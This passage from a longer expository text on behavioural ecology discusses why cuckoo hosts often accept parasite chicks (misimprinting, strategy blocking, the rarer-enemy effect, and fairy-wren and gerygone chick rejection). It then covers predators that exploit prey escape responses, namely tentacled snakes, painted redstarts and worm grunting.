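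This conclusion depends heavily on mafia parasites returning to the same host. In another model, where they were no more likely to return, hosts did best by always rejecting. Hoover and Robinson showed that cowbirds often parasitised the warblers' new nests, but they did not show that the female who destroyed a nest also laid in the next one. Genetic tests of the cowbird eggs, combined with nest cameras, could show whether she did. If different females usually laid in the new nests, or if hosts that had lost a nest rejected the next egg just as often, the mafia model would not apply.

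## Learned recognition and the acceptance of parasite chicks

A reed warbler may throw out an egg that is slightly the wrong colour, yet feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. Mistakes over eggs and punishment by parasites explain little of this. Hosts also don't seem to stop noticing intruders once they have chicks. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* reports that these birds, close relatives of the great reed warbler, rejected 82% of 17 model eggs when they had nestlings.

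One explanation is that birds have to learn what belongs in their nests. A bird breeding for the first time has never seen its own eggs or chicks. If it learns from whatever is in its first nest, it can recognise a foreign egg later, but it may also learn a parasite's egg or chick as its own, a mistake called misimprinting. For hosts of an evicting parasite, misimprinting on a chick could do so much harm that they are better off never learning to recognise chicks.

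### How hosts learn their own eggs

Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, recorded how great reed warblers at Nagano, Japan, responded to 65 real cuckoo eggs. More recent papers call the Japanese birds Oriental reed warblers. The birds rejected 21 of 24 eggs early in the breeding season, 10 of 33 in the middle and all 8 at the end.

This pattern would be odd if birds were born either accepting or rejecting cuckoo eggs. The team suspected that inexperience was the cause, because yearlings tend to breed in the middle of the season and the latest nests are mostly second attempts. They caught 49 of the females and looked for the ragged tail feathers that many yearlings keep from their juvenile plumage. Of the 19 females with these feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of the other 30.

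Lotem and colleagues argue that a young female does better to learn a whole clutch before she starts rejecting eggs. She could start sooner if she learned only her first egg, but the eggs in a clutch vary, and she might then throw out a later one of her own because it was darker. If a cuckoo lays in the clutch she learns from, she may accept similar eggs for the rest of her life. This risk may be worth taking when cuckoos visit fewer than about 20% of nests. Acceptance by young birds would then be part of an equilibrium, and cuckoos could survive in a population where nearly every bird eventually becomes a rejecter.

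The same researchers tested this idea in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1995). They found that younger females do lay more variable clutches. The warblers also rejected 31 of 33 eggs painted dark brown, so nearly all of the birds were able to reject eggs.

Their main experiment limited how much a female saw of her own eggs. They replaced one egg with a dark brown one on the fifth morning of laying at some nests, and replaced every egg with a brown one soon after the female laid it at others. The table shows how many females rejected brown eggs. Early breeders are mostly older birds, and mid-season breeders include many yearlings.

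| Eggs replaced | Early breeders | Mid-season breeders |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19 of 19 | 12 of 13 |
| All | 18 of 19 | 10 of 17 |

Older females seem to have remembered their eggs from earlier years, while many of the younger ones needed to see their own eggs first. After twelve females had incubated the brown eggs for three days, the team gave each one back one of her original eggs. Three of the four early breeders threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders did so, and she took more than 72 hours.

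None of the twelve females rejected her own egg. A young bird that had imprinted only on brown eggs should have treated her own as foreign, and that response would have been the best evidence for imprinting. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the females may have glimpsed their own eggs before the team took them, or that they have an inborn preference for learning eggs like their own.

In another experiment, mid-season breeders rejected a light brown egg at 22 of 32 first nests. Other mid-season breeders incubated their own eggs for six days before the team removed the clutch, and when they nested again they rejected the light brown egg at 20 of 22 nests. They might have rejected it more often because they had matured between nests, but maturation can't explain the egg-replacement results, which compared birds at the same stage of the season.

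Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, tested great reed warblers in Hungary, where they knew the ages of some of the females. They put a foreign egg in each nest before the host began laying and removed it later if the bird had kept it. When the host had five eggs of her own, they swapped one for a second foreign egg. Seven of eight first-time breeders accepted both foreign eggs, and the eighth ejected both. Older birds rejected more of the foreign eggs, and four of the eleven accepted the first but rejected the second.

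Older birds have had more chances to see cuckoos as well as more experience with eggs, and both may contribute to the difference. Moskát and colleagues did not follow the young females into another year to see whether they had learned to recognise the foreign egg as their own. An earlier experiment in the same population counts against the simplest kind of imprinting. Researchers painted extra spots on eggs soon after the females laid them, but these females still rejected spotted eggs as often as other females did.

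Some recognition doesn't depend on the current clutch. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (Yan, Wang and Liang, 2025) reports that warblers in north-eastern China rejected plain white budgerigar eggs from all 12 nests where the eggs were added before the hosts had laid. The warblers accepted all 30 eggs taken from other warblers, whether or not the hosts had begun laying, so they weren't simply rejecting every egg they found. Yan and colleagues did not compare first-time breeders with older birds, so the warblers could have been using an inborn template or remembering eggs from the year before.

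### Why learning could help with eggs but not with chicks

Arnon Lotem applied this reasoning to chicks in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). If a cuckoo lays in a young warbler's first nest, the warbler sees the cuckoo's egg among its own. But once the cuckoo has hatched and pushed out the warbler's eggs or chicks, the warbler sees only the cuckoo chick. A warbler that learned to recognize chicks from this first brood would accept cuckoo chicks in later years and reject its own.

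A simplified two-season example, which is not Lotem's own calculation, shows the problem. Suppose cuckoos lay in a share *q* of nests and the host accepts their eggs. A learner treats the chicks in its first nest as its own kind and rejects any other kind the next year. Rejecting a cuckoo chick is worth *b* broods, because the parents can nest again or save their strength. The table compares a learner with a bird that accepts every chick.

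| First season | Second season | Chance | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own brood | Own brood | (1 − *q*)² | none |
| Own brood | Cuckoo chick | *q*(1 − *q*) | gains *b* broods |
| Cuckoo chick | Own brood | *q*(1 − *q*) | loses one brood |
| Cuckoo chick | Cuckoo chick | *q*² | none |

Learning gains *q*(1 − *q*)*b* and loses *q*(1 − *q*), so the net change is *q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − 1) broods. Learning is therefore worthwhile only if *b* is greater than one brood, whatever the parasitism rate. If *q* is 20% and *b* is 0.3, a learner raises about 7% fewer broods over the two seasons than a bird that accepts every chick. Further seasons don't change which bird does better, because each season adds to the gains and losses in the same proportion.

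*b* is unlikely to be much more than one. At Nagano, 13 of 25 replacement nests produced young, compared with 20 of 44 undisturbed nests, so a pair that always had time to nest again might recover about one brood. But the pairs that renested at Nagano had lost eggs. A pair that rejects a cuckoo chick starts again later, and some pairs will not have enough of the breeding season left.

Misimprinting does less harm with eggs. A female that has learned both her own eggs and the cuckoo's will keep both kinds the next year. She rejects cuckoo eggs no better than a bird that never learned, but she doesn't throw out her own clutch. If learning leads to no other mistakes, it is worthwhile for any *b* above zero. The same applies to chicks if the parasite grows up beside the host's young. According to *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, this is why chick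 rejection occurs mostly where the two kinds grow up together.

American coots show that parents can make this kind of mistake. Coots often lay in one another's nests, so the foreign chicks belong to the same species. Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject*, swapped chicks between nests and found that parents use the first chicks to hatch as a standard and discriminate against later chicks that don't match. Parents given foreign chicks first could turn against their own young. If a native and a foreign chick appeared first together, both kinds did equally well, Science News reports.

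The rule works for coots because their own eggs usually hatch first. Science News reports that a clutch has about nine eggs, which hatch over three to ten days, and that the first three chicks are typically the parents' own. The University of California, Santa Cruz, where both researchers worked, says coots learn their chicks afresh each year, so a mistake in one year need not affect the next. But cuckoo and cowbird chicks tend to hatch before the host's. A reed warbler that used the coots' rule would take the cuckoo chick as its standard, and the cuckoo would usually leave it no other chicks to compare.

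### Objections to the misimprinting explanation

Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that Lotem's model assumes first-time breeders cannot reject a parasite. In many hosts they often do, and most studies have found that a female's age does not affect how well she recognises foreign eggs. In hosts that reject almost every foreign egg, there is no variation for experience to explain. The later Hungarian results support an effect of age in great reed warblers, but Moskát and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of studies of other cuckoo hosts, and one of great reed warblers further north, found none.

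These findings are mostly about eggs, and a bird could recognise its eggs by instinct but still have to learn what its chicks look like. The more serious objection is that chick recognition need not be learned. A bird with an inborn template of its own chicks could not misimprint on a cuckoo. Lotem's argument may explain why hosts don't learn to recognise chicks, but not why they haven't evolved to recognise them by instinct.

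Lack of ability seems an unlikely reason for hosts to accept parasite chicks. In *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, Grim (2006) reviewed the explanations then available and argued that nearly all groups of birds have mental and behavioural abilities they could use to discriminate against parasite chicks. Hosts of the common cuckoo don't seem to use them for this.

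Biologists may also have missed some cases of rejection. Grim points out that many studies stopped before the parasite left the nest, although hosts sometimes abandon a chick late or stop feeding it after it has fledged. Hosts may also give it less or poorer food, so that it grows slowly but survives. Even so, acceptance seems common, and Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hosts often cannot recognise parasite chicks.

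### Hosts that abandon cuckoo chicks

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, is one exception. It rarely removes foreign eggs, and *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* reports a removal rate of 10.6% even for model eggs unlike its own. But Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, found that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests holding a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest holding a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick. They never deserted their own broods.

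Both cuckoos evict the host's young, so Lotem's model predicts no learned recognition in fairy-wrens. The fairy-wrens can't have been responding only to finding a single chick, or they would have abandoned both species equally often. *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host* (Grim 2006) suggests that part of the cue is the structure of the chick's begging calls.

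Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises on fairy-wrens, while the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally, so we would expect the specialist's chick to be the better mimic. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) argues that the mimicry evolved because fairy-wrens reject chicks. Scientific American reports that the chicks of each bronze-cuckoo species look almost identical to their hosts' chicks. Where one species uses several hosts, its chicks vary in appearance to match them. Such close matching would be hard to explain if no host discriminated between chicks, although a parasite and its host can look alike for other reasons.

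Reed warblers sometimes abandon cuckoo chicks too, but apparently without recognising them. At fish ponds in the Czech Republic, they deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks, or about 16%. Reed warbler chicks leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, while cuckoo chicks in the area stay for 17 to 21 days. The parents might abandon the cuckoo because it is alone, because feeding it exhausts them, or because it stays too long.

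Grim tested these possibilities by swapping reed warbler broods of different ages. Some parents received younger chicks, which they had to feed for about five days longer than usual, and others received older ones that left early. In each group, some broods had one chick and others had four. A single chick needs much less food than an ordinary brood, so exhaustion should not cause parents to desert it.

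| Time the parents had to feed chicks | One chick and four chicks combined | Broods deserted |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than normal | 30 | 0 |
| Normal | 48 | 0 |
| Longer than normal | 27 | 6 |

All six desertions were in the 27 nests where care was prolonged. If desertions had been spread at random over all 105 nests, this would have happened less than one time in 5,000. Three of the deserted nests held single chicks and three held broods of four, so the cue seems to be the length of care, not the number of chicks or the amount of food they need.

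This defence avoids misimprinting because the parents don't need to know what their own chicks look like. It also seems to do them little harm, since normal broods always left within 13 days and parents deserted none of the 78 normal or shortened broods by mistake. But a brood that grew unusually slowly might be at risk, because the six broods that parents did desert were all reed warbler chicks.

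Grim argues that the cuckoo cannot easily evolve a way around the rule. Its chick already grows as fast as the warblers' feeding allows, and its feet are too weak for it to leave the nest before it is about 16 days old. Mimicry would not help it either. But parents that desert at two weeks have already given about a third of the care that a cuckoo needs, and the cuckoo has already destroyed their own brood. Desertion still saves them roughly another month of feeding.

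Most of the parents in the study did not desert. Grim suggests this is because cuckoos have used this population for only a short time, which would also fit its fairly low rate of egg rejection. The warblers vary in how long they will feed chicks, and some cuckoos happen to get more patient parents.

### When rejecting eggs makes chicks rare

Another explanation for why hosts don't reject chicks is that they already reject eggs. A host that removes every cuckoo egg never meets a cuckoo chick, so recognising chicks would be no use to it. Biologists call this "strategy blocking", where an effective earlier defence weakens selection for a later one.

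*Evolution in a host-parasite system* (Britton 2009) models how host defences could depend on how common cuckoos are. In the model, a richer environment supports more hosts, which support more cuckoos. Hosts with no defence do best when cuckoos are rare. As parasitism increases, one defence becomes worthwhile and eventually spreads through the population.

Parasitism can then increase further, but only up to a point, because too many cuckoos would leave the hosts unable to replace themselves. With values chosen for reed warblers, egg rejection spreads first. After that, parasitism never becomes heavy enough to make chick rejection worth adding, although it would have been better than no defence at some parasitism rates.

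When the model uses figures for fairy-wrens, chick rejection spreads and blocks egg rejection instead. This happens because fairy-wrens have a much better chance of raising another brood in the same season after deserting a cuckoo chick. Britton attributes that better chance to the long Australian breeding season and the short time that fairy-wren eggs take to hatch.

Britton wrote that no host was known to reject both the eggs and the chicks of its parasite. The Czech reed warblers seem to reject both, though neither very often, so one defence need not completely exclude the other. This doesn't refute the model, which allows both defences in hosts that reproduce quickly relative to their death rate, if the environment is rich enough.

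Grim's version of the argument is the "rarer enemy" effect. It extends the rare-enemy effect, in which selection to resist an enemy is weak because few victims meet it. Cuckoo eggs may already be uncommon, and hosts make cuckoo chicks rarer still by rejecting some of the eggs. Grim adds that chick rejection needs stronger selection to evolve than egg rejection does, because the host usually gains less from it.

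To estimate how much this could matter, suppose cuckoos lay in 20% of nests, rejecting a cuckoo chick is worth 0.3 of a brood, and birds that reject chicks mistakenly reject 1% of their own broods. The calculation leaves out nests that fail for other reasons.

| Cuckoo eggs the host rejects | Nests with a cuckoo chick | Effect of rejecting chicks, in broods per 100 nests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +5.2 |
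| 50% | 10% | +2.1 |
| 90% | 2% | −0.4 |

Chick rejection is worthwhile here if cuckoo chicks are in more than about 3% of nests. Hosts would therefore have to reject more than about 84% of cuckoo eggs before chick rejection stopped being worthwhile. Many hosts that can reject badly matched eggs reject far fewer real cuckoo eggs than this. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen kept 81% of real cuckoo eggs, so they would have met cuckoo chicks nearly as often as cuckoo eggs.

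Hungarian great reed warblers are even harder to explain. Moskát and colleagues report that cuckoos parasitised about 64% of nests in the area and that the warblers reject about a third of natural cuckoo eggs on average. If no nests were lost to other causes, around 40% would produce a cuckoo chick. So if these warblers usually accept cuckoo chicks, the reason is not that the chicks are rare today. Rarity could have been the reason in the past, if the warblers rejected more cuckoo eggs before the cuckoos became good mimics.

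Rarity also matters less if a defence does no harm when there is no parasite. The Czech reed warblers' time limit may be nearly harmless in this way. Suppose a bird with the time limit never loses its own brood because of it, and deserting a cuckoo chick is worth 0.2 of a brood. If 5% of nests contain a cuckoo chick, the bird has an advantage of about 1%. In the simple genetic model used earlier for egg rejection, the time limit would spread from one bird in 10,000 to half the population in about 880 generations. That is slow, but some races of the common cuckoo have been with their hosts for much longer.

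### A test with gerygones

Before anyone had reported a host throwing out a living cuckoo chick, Grim predicted that the hosts that discriminate against chicks would mostly be those that accept parasite eggs because they can't tell them from their own. Gerygones, small warblers of Australia and nearby islands, later provided a good test.

Two research teams filmed Australian gerygones picking up live little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their bills and throwing them out of the nest. Grim reports that parents in one study acted almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could harm their own young, and made no mistakes in a small sample. Parents in the other study made some mistakes. Rejecting the chick this early can save most of the current brood, while a fairy-wren or reed warbler that deserts a lone cuckoo has to start a new brood.

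The best figures come from New Caledonia, where the fan-tailed gerygone is the only host of the local shining bronze-cuckoo. Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018), in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, found cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 active nests (16%). The gerygones accepted all the cuckoo eggs but threw out the cuckoo chicks, usually within 24 hours of hatching, and never their own.

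The rarer-enemy argument predicts this, because hosts that accept the eggs face a chick from every egg that hatches. Gerygones may still be able to reject eggs. The ornithologist Richard Noske told Grim that they can eject experimental eggs unlike their own. The cuckoo's dark eggs, however, are hard to see in the gerygones' dim, domed nests. Grim suggests that the dark eggs may have evolved because hosts rejected more visible ones. Once an egg defence stopped working against the parasite, it would no longer prevent a defence against chicks from evolving.

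Keeping the cuckoo egg until it hatches may also benefit the host. Gerygones lay few eggs, and more than one cuckoo may visit the same nest. If a second cuckoo removes an egg at random from a nest holding two host eggs and one cuckoo egg, it will take a host egg two times out of three. If the host had already ejected the first cuckoo's egg, the second cuckoo would be certain to take one of the host's. This egg dilution effect could favour waiting to reject the chick, even in a host that could see the egg.

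It isn't clear how gerygones recognise the cuckoo chick. In New Caledonia, their own chicks can be pinkish-grey or dark brown, sometimes in the same brood, and the cuckoos at the study sites resembled the paler form. Attisano and colleagues photographed newly hatched chicks and modelled how they would look to a bird. The two gerygone forms differed more from each other than the cuckoo did from the paler form. A parent relying on sight alone should therefore sometimes make mistakes with a mixed brood. The colour analysis included only three cuckoo chicks, but it suggests that parents also use smell, sound or some other cue. Begging calls seem unlikely to be that cue, since they usually take three or four days to develop a clear structure.

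Gerygones may also escape the problem in Lotem's model. In the Australian studies, the cuckoo chicks that the parents ejected had hatched shortly after the host's own. The parents could have learned from their own chicks first, as coots do, although Grim thinks this is unlikely because they had so little time. Comparing first-time breeders with older birds would help show whether the recognition is learned or inborn.

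Gerygones and superb fairy-wrens both fit the prediction that chick rejection evolves in hosts that fail to keep out parasite eggs. Dunnocks also fail to keep them out, so egg rejection can't explain why they haven't evolved a defence against the chick. Misimprinting might explain it, because the cuckoo hatches first and leaves no dunnock chicks for comparison. Dunnocks may also lack the necessary genetic variant. To test misimprinting, researchers could give a cuckoo chick to some dunnocks breeding for the first time and leave others with their own brood, then put a cuckoo chick in both groups' nests the following year. If both groups raised it equally readily, dunnocks probably don't learn to recognise chicks from their first brood. That result would fit Lotem's argument, but it wouldn't explain why dunnocks have no inborn recognition.

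## Rare enemies that exploit a useful response

The idea that hosts tolerate cuckoo chicks because they seldom meet them builds on the rare-enemy effect, which Richard Dawkins described in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). The clearest examples are predators that use a victim's own defence to catch it. A fish that darts away from a sudden disturbance escapes most of its enemies, so it may do better to keep this reflex even if one uncommon predator can use it to catch the fish.

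### When an exploitable response is still worth having

A response persists as long as it saves more lives than it loses, or

*C* × *b* > *R* × *h*.

*C* is the number of attacks by common enemies, and *b* is how much the response lowers the chance of dying in each one. *R* is the number of attacks by the rare enemy, and *h* is how much the response raises the chance of dying in each one.

Suppose ordinary predators catch 60% of the fish that stay put and 20% of those that dart away, so *b* is 0.4. The rare predator catches 30% of the fish that stay put and 80% of those that dart away, so *h* is 0.5. The table shows the reflex's effect per 100 attacks.

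| Attacks by the rare predator | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.5 | 39.1 |
| 10% | 36 | 5 | 31 |
| 30% | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| 50% | 20 | 25 | −5 |

With these figures, the fish should keep the reflex unless the rare predator makes more than about 44% of all attacks. Even a fairly common enemy could therefore exploit the reflex without making it harmful overall.

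A fish would do better still if it could tell the rare predator from the others and stay put only for that one. Rarity makes this harder to evolve because even a small added risk in ordinary attacks can outweigh the benefit. Suppose telling the predators apart takes a little extra time, which raises the chance of dying in an ordinary attack from 20% to 21%. If there are 100 ordinary attacks for each attack by the rare predator, the delay causes one death on average, while recognising the rare predator prevents only half a death. If there are only ten, the delay causes a tenth of a death, far fewer than the ability prevents.

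Even if telling them apart had no drawbacks, the ability would spread slowly. If one fish in 1,000 meets the rare predator before breeding, a fish that avoids the mistake has an advantage of about 0.05%. In the simple genetic model used earlier for egg rejection, the ability would take about 18,000 generations to spread from one fish in 10,000 to half the population. A single new copy of the variant would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the first generations. In a pond with a few hundred breeding fish, chance would affect the variant's fate far more than selection.

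An enemy can be rare compared with other enemies or with its prey. Its share of all attacks determines whether the reflex is worth keeping, while how often each prey animal meets it determines how strongly selection favours a special defence. In one model in McLean, Herberstein and Kokko's *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024), each prey animal's risk of attack is the number of predators times their attack rate, divided by the number of prey. If ten predators each attack one of 10,000 prey once a day, each prey animal faces an attack about once every 1,000 days. Selection on the prey gets stronger as predators become more common and weaker as other causes of death increase.

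### Snakes that startle fish towards their jaws

The tentacled snake (*Erpeton tentaculatus*) lives in fresh water in Thailand, Cambodia and southern Vietnam, and eats only fish. Its hunting method depends on how fish escape, as the biologist Kenneth Catania explains in *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* (2017). A fish has two giant nerve cells, called Mauthner cells, one on each side of its brainstem. When a sound or a jolt of water comes from the left, the left cell usually fires first. Its signal crosses to the right side of the body and contracts the muscles there, while other nerve cells stop the left muscles from contracting. In this escape, called a C-start, the fish bends into a C shape away from the disturbance, then flicks its tail to swim off.

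Small fish can begin to turn within 6 milliseconds and are fully bent within 25. The snake's head takes about 25 milliseconds to reach a fish, so a snake that aimed at the fish's starting position would often miss.

The snake instead exploits the C-start. It lies still with its head and neck bent into a J and waits for a fish to swim into the bend. Just before striking, it moves a part of its body that lies on the opposite side of the fish from its head. This feint makes a pressure wave, which Catania recorded with an underwater microphone. The fish turns away from the wave and towards the snake's jaws. In 120 trials with four snakes, 78% of the fish turned towards the head, according to Vanderbilt University's *Water snake with a unique angle* (2009).

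If the fish is at a right angle to the jaws, the feint can only send it to one side. The snake then strikes where the fish's head is about to be. It can't be following the fish's movement, because it strikes before the fish moves. In *Evolution of Brains and Behavior for Optimal Foraging* (2013), Catania reports that when a fish turned the wrong way or didn't react, the snake usually still struck where a normal escape would have taken the fish's head. Snakes almost always missed fish that did not make a C-start.

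Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested whether snakes have to learn this by using young snakes that had never hunted. He put each one in shallow water above a channel containing a live fish, with a thin plastic sheet between them so that the snake could see the fish and strike at it but never catch it. Ten snakes each made ten strikes at a fish roughly at a right angle to their jaws. The feint triggered 88 escapes in the 100 trials, and 74 of them went away from the feint. On average, the snakes aimed 5.3 millimetres to the far side of the fish's head, which is where most of the escapes would take it.

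Catania then replaced the plastic with glass, which blocked the pressure wave. In 20 trials with two other snakes, the fish never made a C-start, but the snakes still aimed an average of 6 millimetres to the far side. This shows that the fish respond to sound or water movement, not to the sight of the snake, and that the snakes' aim doesn't depend on what the fish does. Young snakes must inherit at least part of this ability, so snakes have probably been striking at escaping fish for many generations.

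The evidence about the fish is weaker. Catania used a single fathead minnow for all 120 of these trials, and later found that some other fish responded less readily through the plastic sheet. With a thinner film, the feint worked on a range of minnows and on wild-caught mosquitofish. Both species are native to North America and did not evolve alongside the snake, so we can't tell from these trials whether fish in Thailand or Cambodia have become harder to fool.

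### Redstarts that flush insects into the air

Most birds that hunt insects move as little as possible, as Malcom explains in *Flush-pursuers fake out fleeing prey*. The painted redstart (*Myioborus pictus*), a small bird that breeds in Arizona, instead hops along branches with its boldly patterned wings and tail spread, turning from side to side. Many insects take off when something moves nearby, which usually helps them escape birds that pick food off leaves and bark, but the redstart chases them through the air.

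Jablonski (2003), in *The Painted Redstart (Myioborus pictus L.) Search Rate*, followed 19 marked birds in an Arizona canyon. Chases made up a median of 91.9% of their attacks when they displayed on more than three-quarters of their hops, and 71.2% when they displayed on fewer than a quarter. When displaying, the birds chased more prey and tended to peck less, but they did not attack more often overall. Part of the difference could come from where they chose to display, since redstarts seem to learn which places have insects that are easy to flush.

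Chasing may bring redstarts better meals. Jablonski and Lee (2018), in *Painted Redstarts (Myioborus Pictus) Attack Larger Prey when Using Flush-Pursue Strategy*, estimated the size of 32 insects that redstarts chased and 52 prey that they pecked. The typical chased insect was half to one bill length long, while the typical pecked item was under 2 millimetres.

The display also influences which way the insects fly. Jablonski (2001), in *Sensory exploitation of prey*, found that the direction of 80% of wild redstarts' chases suggested that the insect had flown into the area the bird sees with both eyes, where distance is easier to judge. When he presented model redstarts to flies, the flies flew away from the raised, fanned tail, which is a stronger visual stimulus than the head, and towards the space in front of the bird's forehead. As with the snake's feint, one part of the predator's body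 drives the prey towards the part that catches it.

A better escape system may make an insect easier to flush. Many flies have giant nerve fibres that carry the escape signal from the brain towards the muscles. Jabłoński and Strausfeld (2001), in *Exploitation of an ancient escape circuit by an avian predator*, found that flies with thick, short fibres took off at a greater distance from the bird than flies with thin, long ones. Thick, short fibres deliver the signal sooner, which should help against most predators. An early take-off also gives the fly a longer head start, so a fly that is easier to flush may not be easier to catch.

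### Worms that come up for the wrong enemy

In Florida's Apalachicola National Forest, people collect earthworms for bait by driving a wooden stake into the ground and rubbing it with a flat piece of iron, which they call worm grunting. In *Worm Grunting, Fiddling, and Charming*, Catania (2008) counted 262 large earthworms coming up around one stake, few of them more than ten metres away. Uncollected worms crawled off and burrowed back into the soil, but the five he timed took an average of 49 minutes. Ants, beetles, lizards and snakes attacked some of the exposed worms, and others died in the heat.

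Charles Darwin mentioned a common belief that worms leave their burrows when the ground trembles because they think a mole is after them. Another explanation is that the vibrations feel like rain and the worms come up to avoid drowning. To compare the two, Catania let worms burrow into soil overnight, then added a mole or exposed them to rain for an hour. He ran three thunderstorm trials and five of each of the others.

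| Worms in each trial | What they experienced | Share that surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50, in a small box | No disturbance | 0.8% |
| 50, in a small box | Artificial downpour | 1.2% |
| 50, in a small box | Live mole | 47% |
| 50, in a small box | Recording of a mole's scratch | 32% |
| 300, in an outdoor bin | Thunderstorm | 0.7% |
| 300, in an outdoor bin | Live mole | 30% |

The few worms that surfaced in the rain took more than 15 minutes, and those that stayed in the waterlogged soil looked healthy afterwards. Rain therefore doesn't explain why these worms surface within moments of grunting, although other earthworm species do come up after many hours in wet soil.

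The recording shows that vibrations can bring the worms up without the smell or touch of a mole. Catania repeated one scratch at varying intervals and made it gradually louder to mimic an approaching mole. The worms began to surface when the vibrations were about as strong as those 8 to 10 metres from a worm grunter.

Grunting resembles a mole's digging closely enough to make worms surface, though the imitation isn't exact. Its vibrations are strongest at about 80 cycles per second, while a digging mole produces a wider range, strongest near 200. The worms mostly crawled away from a mole, but they moved away from the grunter's stake in random directions.

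Coming to the surface makes sense as a defence against moles, which don't hunt there. Moles are also a serious threat. Catania found their tunnels at all eight collecting sites he surveyed, and a captive 42-gram mole ate about 23 local worms a day. He also watched a wild mole in Tennessee tunnel for about an hour while more than 60 earthworms came up around it.

Like people, herring gulls and wood turtles take advantage of this to bring up worms. The gulls paddle their feet on the ground, and the turtles stamp.

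### Is rarity the reason these responses persist?

The experiments show that the predators and bait collectors exploit an escape response. The worm experiments also show which enemy the response normally works against. But none of the experiments tests whether the response persists because the exploiter is rare. Catania writes only that tentacled snakes seem likely to be rare compared with other predators of fish, and Jablonski says that the lower risk from redstarts may make their method possible. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither is backed by a count of how often the prey meet each kind of enemy.

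To test the idea, biologists would have to count attacks as well as deaths. If a response works well against common predators, those predators will kill few of the animals they attack. Stomach contents would then understate the importance of common predators and overstate that of the exploiter.

Bait collectors may not always be rare enemies. Catania estimates that a wild mole might eat three to four thousand worms a year. Collectors can bring up about 500 with two placements of the stake and gather thousands in a few hours. Collectors who return often to the same place could easily kill more worms than a mole does. In the 1960s and 1970s, thousands of people collected worms in the forest for some or all of their income.

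Heavily collected ground would be a good place to test the rare-enemy argument. If collectors had become the main danger there, worms that stayed underground during grunting should have left more descendants. Researchers could compare worms from this ground with worms from uncollected ground, counting how many in each group surface in response to a mole and to a collector's stake. Equal responses wouldn't settle the question, because people may not have been grunting long enough for the worms to evolve, and worms moving in from uncollected ground could also keep the response common. For worms and people, evolutionary lag explains the missing defence about as well as rarity does.

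Lag is a less convincing explanation for the snakes, since their inborn aim suggests they have hunted fish for a long time. The fish may instead be unable to do much better. A fish that has to begin turning within a few milliseconds has almost no time to tell whether a pressure wave comes from a real strike or a feint. If that limits them, the reflex could persist even where snakes make most of the attacks.

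Comparing fish of the same species from waters with many tentacled snakes and waters with none would help separate these explanations. The fish would need to be raised in the laboratory so that learning could not explain a difference. If fish from waters with many snakes turned away from a feint less reliably, they would seem to have evolved a defence, and rarity would be a good explanation for why other fish have not. If they were just as easy to fool even where snakes made most of the attacks, rarity would not be the reason.

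A little evidence of this kind comes from insects. In *Escape Behavior of Neotropical Homopterans in Response to a Flush–Pursuit Predator*, Galatowitsch and Mumme (2004) showed model redstarts to homopterans, sap-sucking insects such as leafhoppers. Camouflaged species were the least likely to flee, and species with structural defences were the most likely. Insects can therefore differ in their sensitivity to a redstart, so a lack of variation is unlikely to explain why they all remain vulnerable. But the camouflaged insects probably stay still because that protects them from many predators, not because they have evolved a defence against redstarts.

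The same experiments found no evidence that insects have become resistant to the redstarts they live with. The plumage of the Costa Rican form of the slate-throated redstart, a close relative of the painted redstart, provoked more escapes than patterns with either more or less white. If the insects were winning the arms race, we would expect the familiar pattern to work worse than the others. Galatowitsch and Mumme suggest that the birds' plumage has adapted to local prey and habitats. The result is consistent with weak selection on the insects, but also with strong selection if the birds have kept up.

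### What happens if the exploiter becomes common

If rarity does protect an exploiter, its success could eventually make its method less effective. A snake that catches more fish can leave more young, so snakes make up a growing share of the fish's enemies. In the example above, once that share passes 44%, fish that ignore the feint leave more descendants than fish that flee from it. As these fish spread, the snakes catch less and their numbers may fall, until fleeing is worthwhile again. In *Tentacled snakes*, Catania likewise expects fish to evolve a defence if the snakes ever become their dominant predator, though he considers this unlikely.

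This resembles Takasu's model of cuckoos, in which rejection by hosts brings parasitism back down to the critical rate. The tentacled snake could be especially vulnerable if fish stopped fleeing, because it is born aiming at where a fleeing fish will be. It would lose the benefit of the feint and also have to change its aim.

Fish might also defend themselves by becoming less predictable. Catania notes that they occasionally turn towards a strike, which saves some of them from the snake. In the trials with young snakes, 14 of the 88 escapes did not go away from the feint. The fish was a North American minnow, so this defence probably didn't evolve against tentacled snakes. Turning the wrong way more often would be dangerous for a fish whose other enemies attack from the direction of the disturbance.

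A shortage of nest sites, a shortage of food in other seasons or their own predators may keep exploiters well below the numbers at which their method would stop working. The prey's response could then remain exploitable indefinitely, with neither side changing much.

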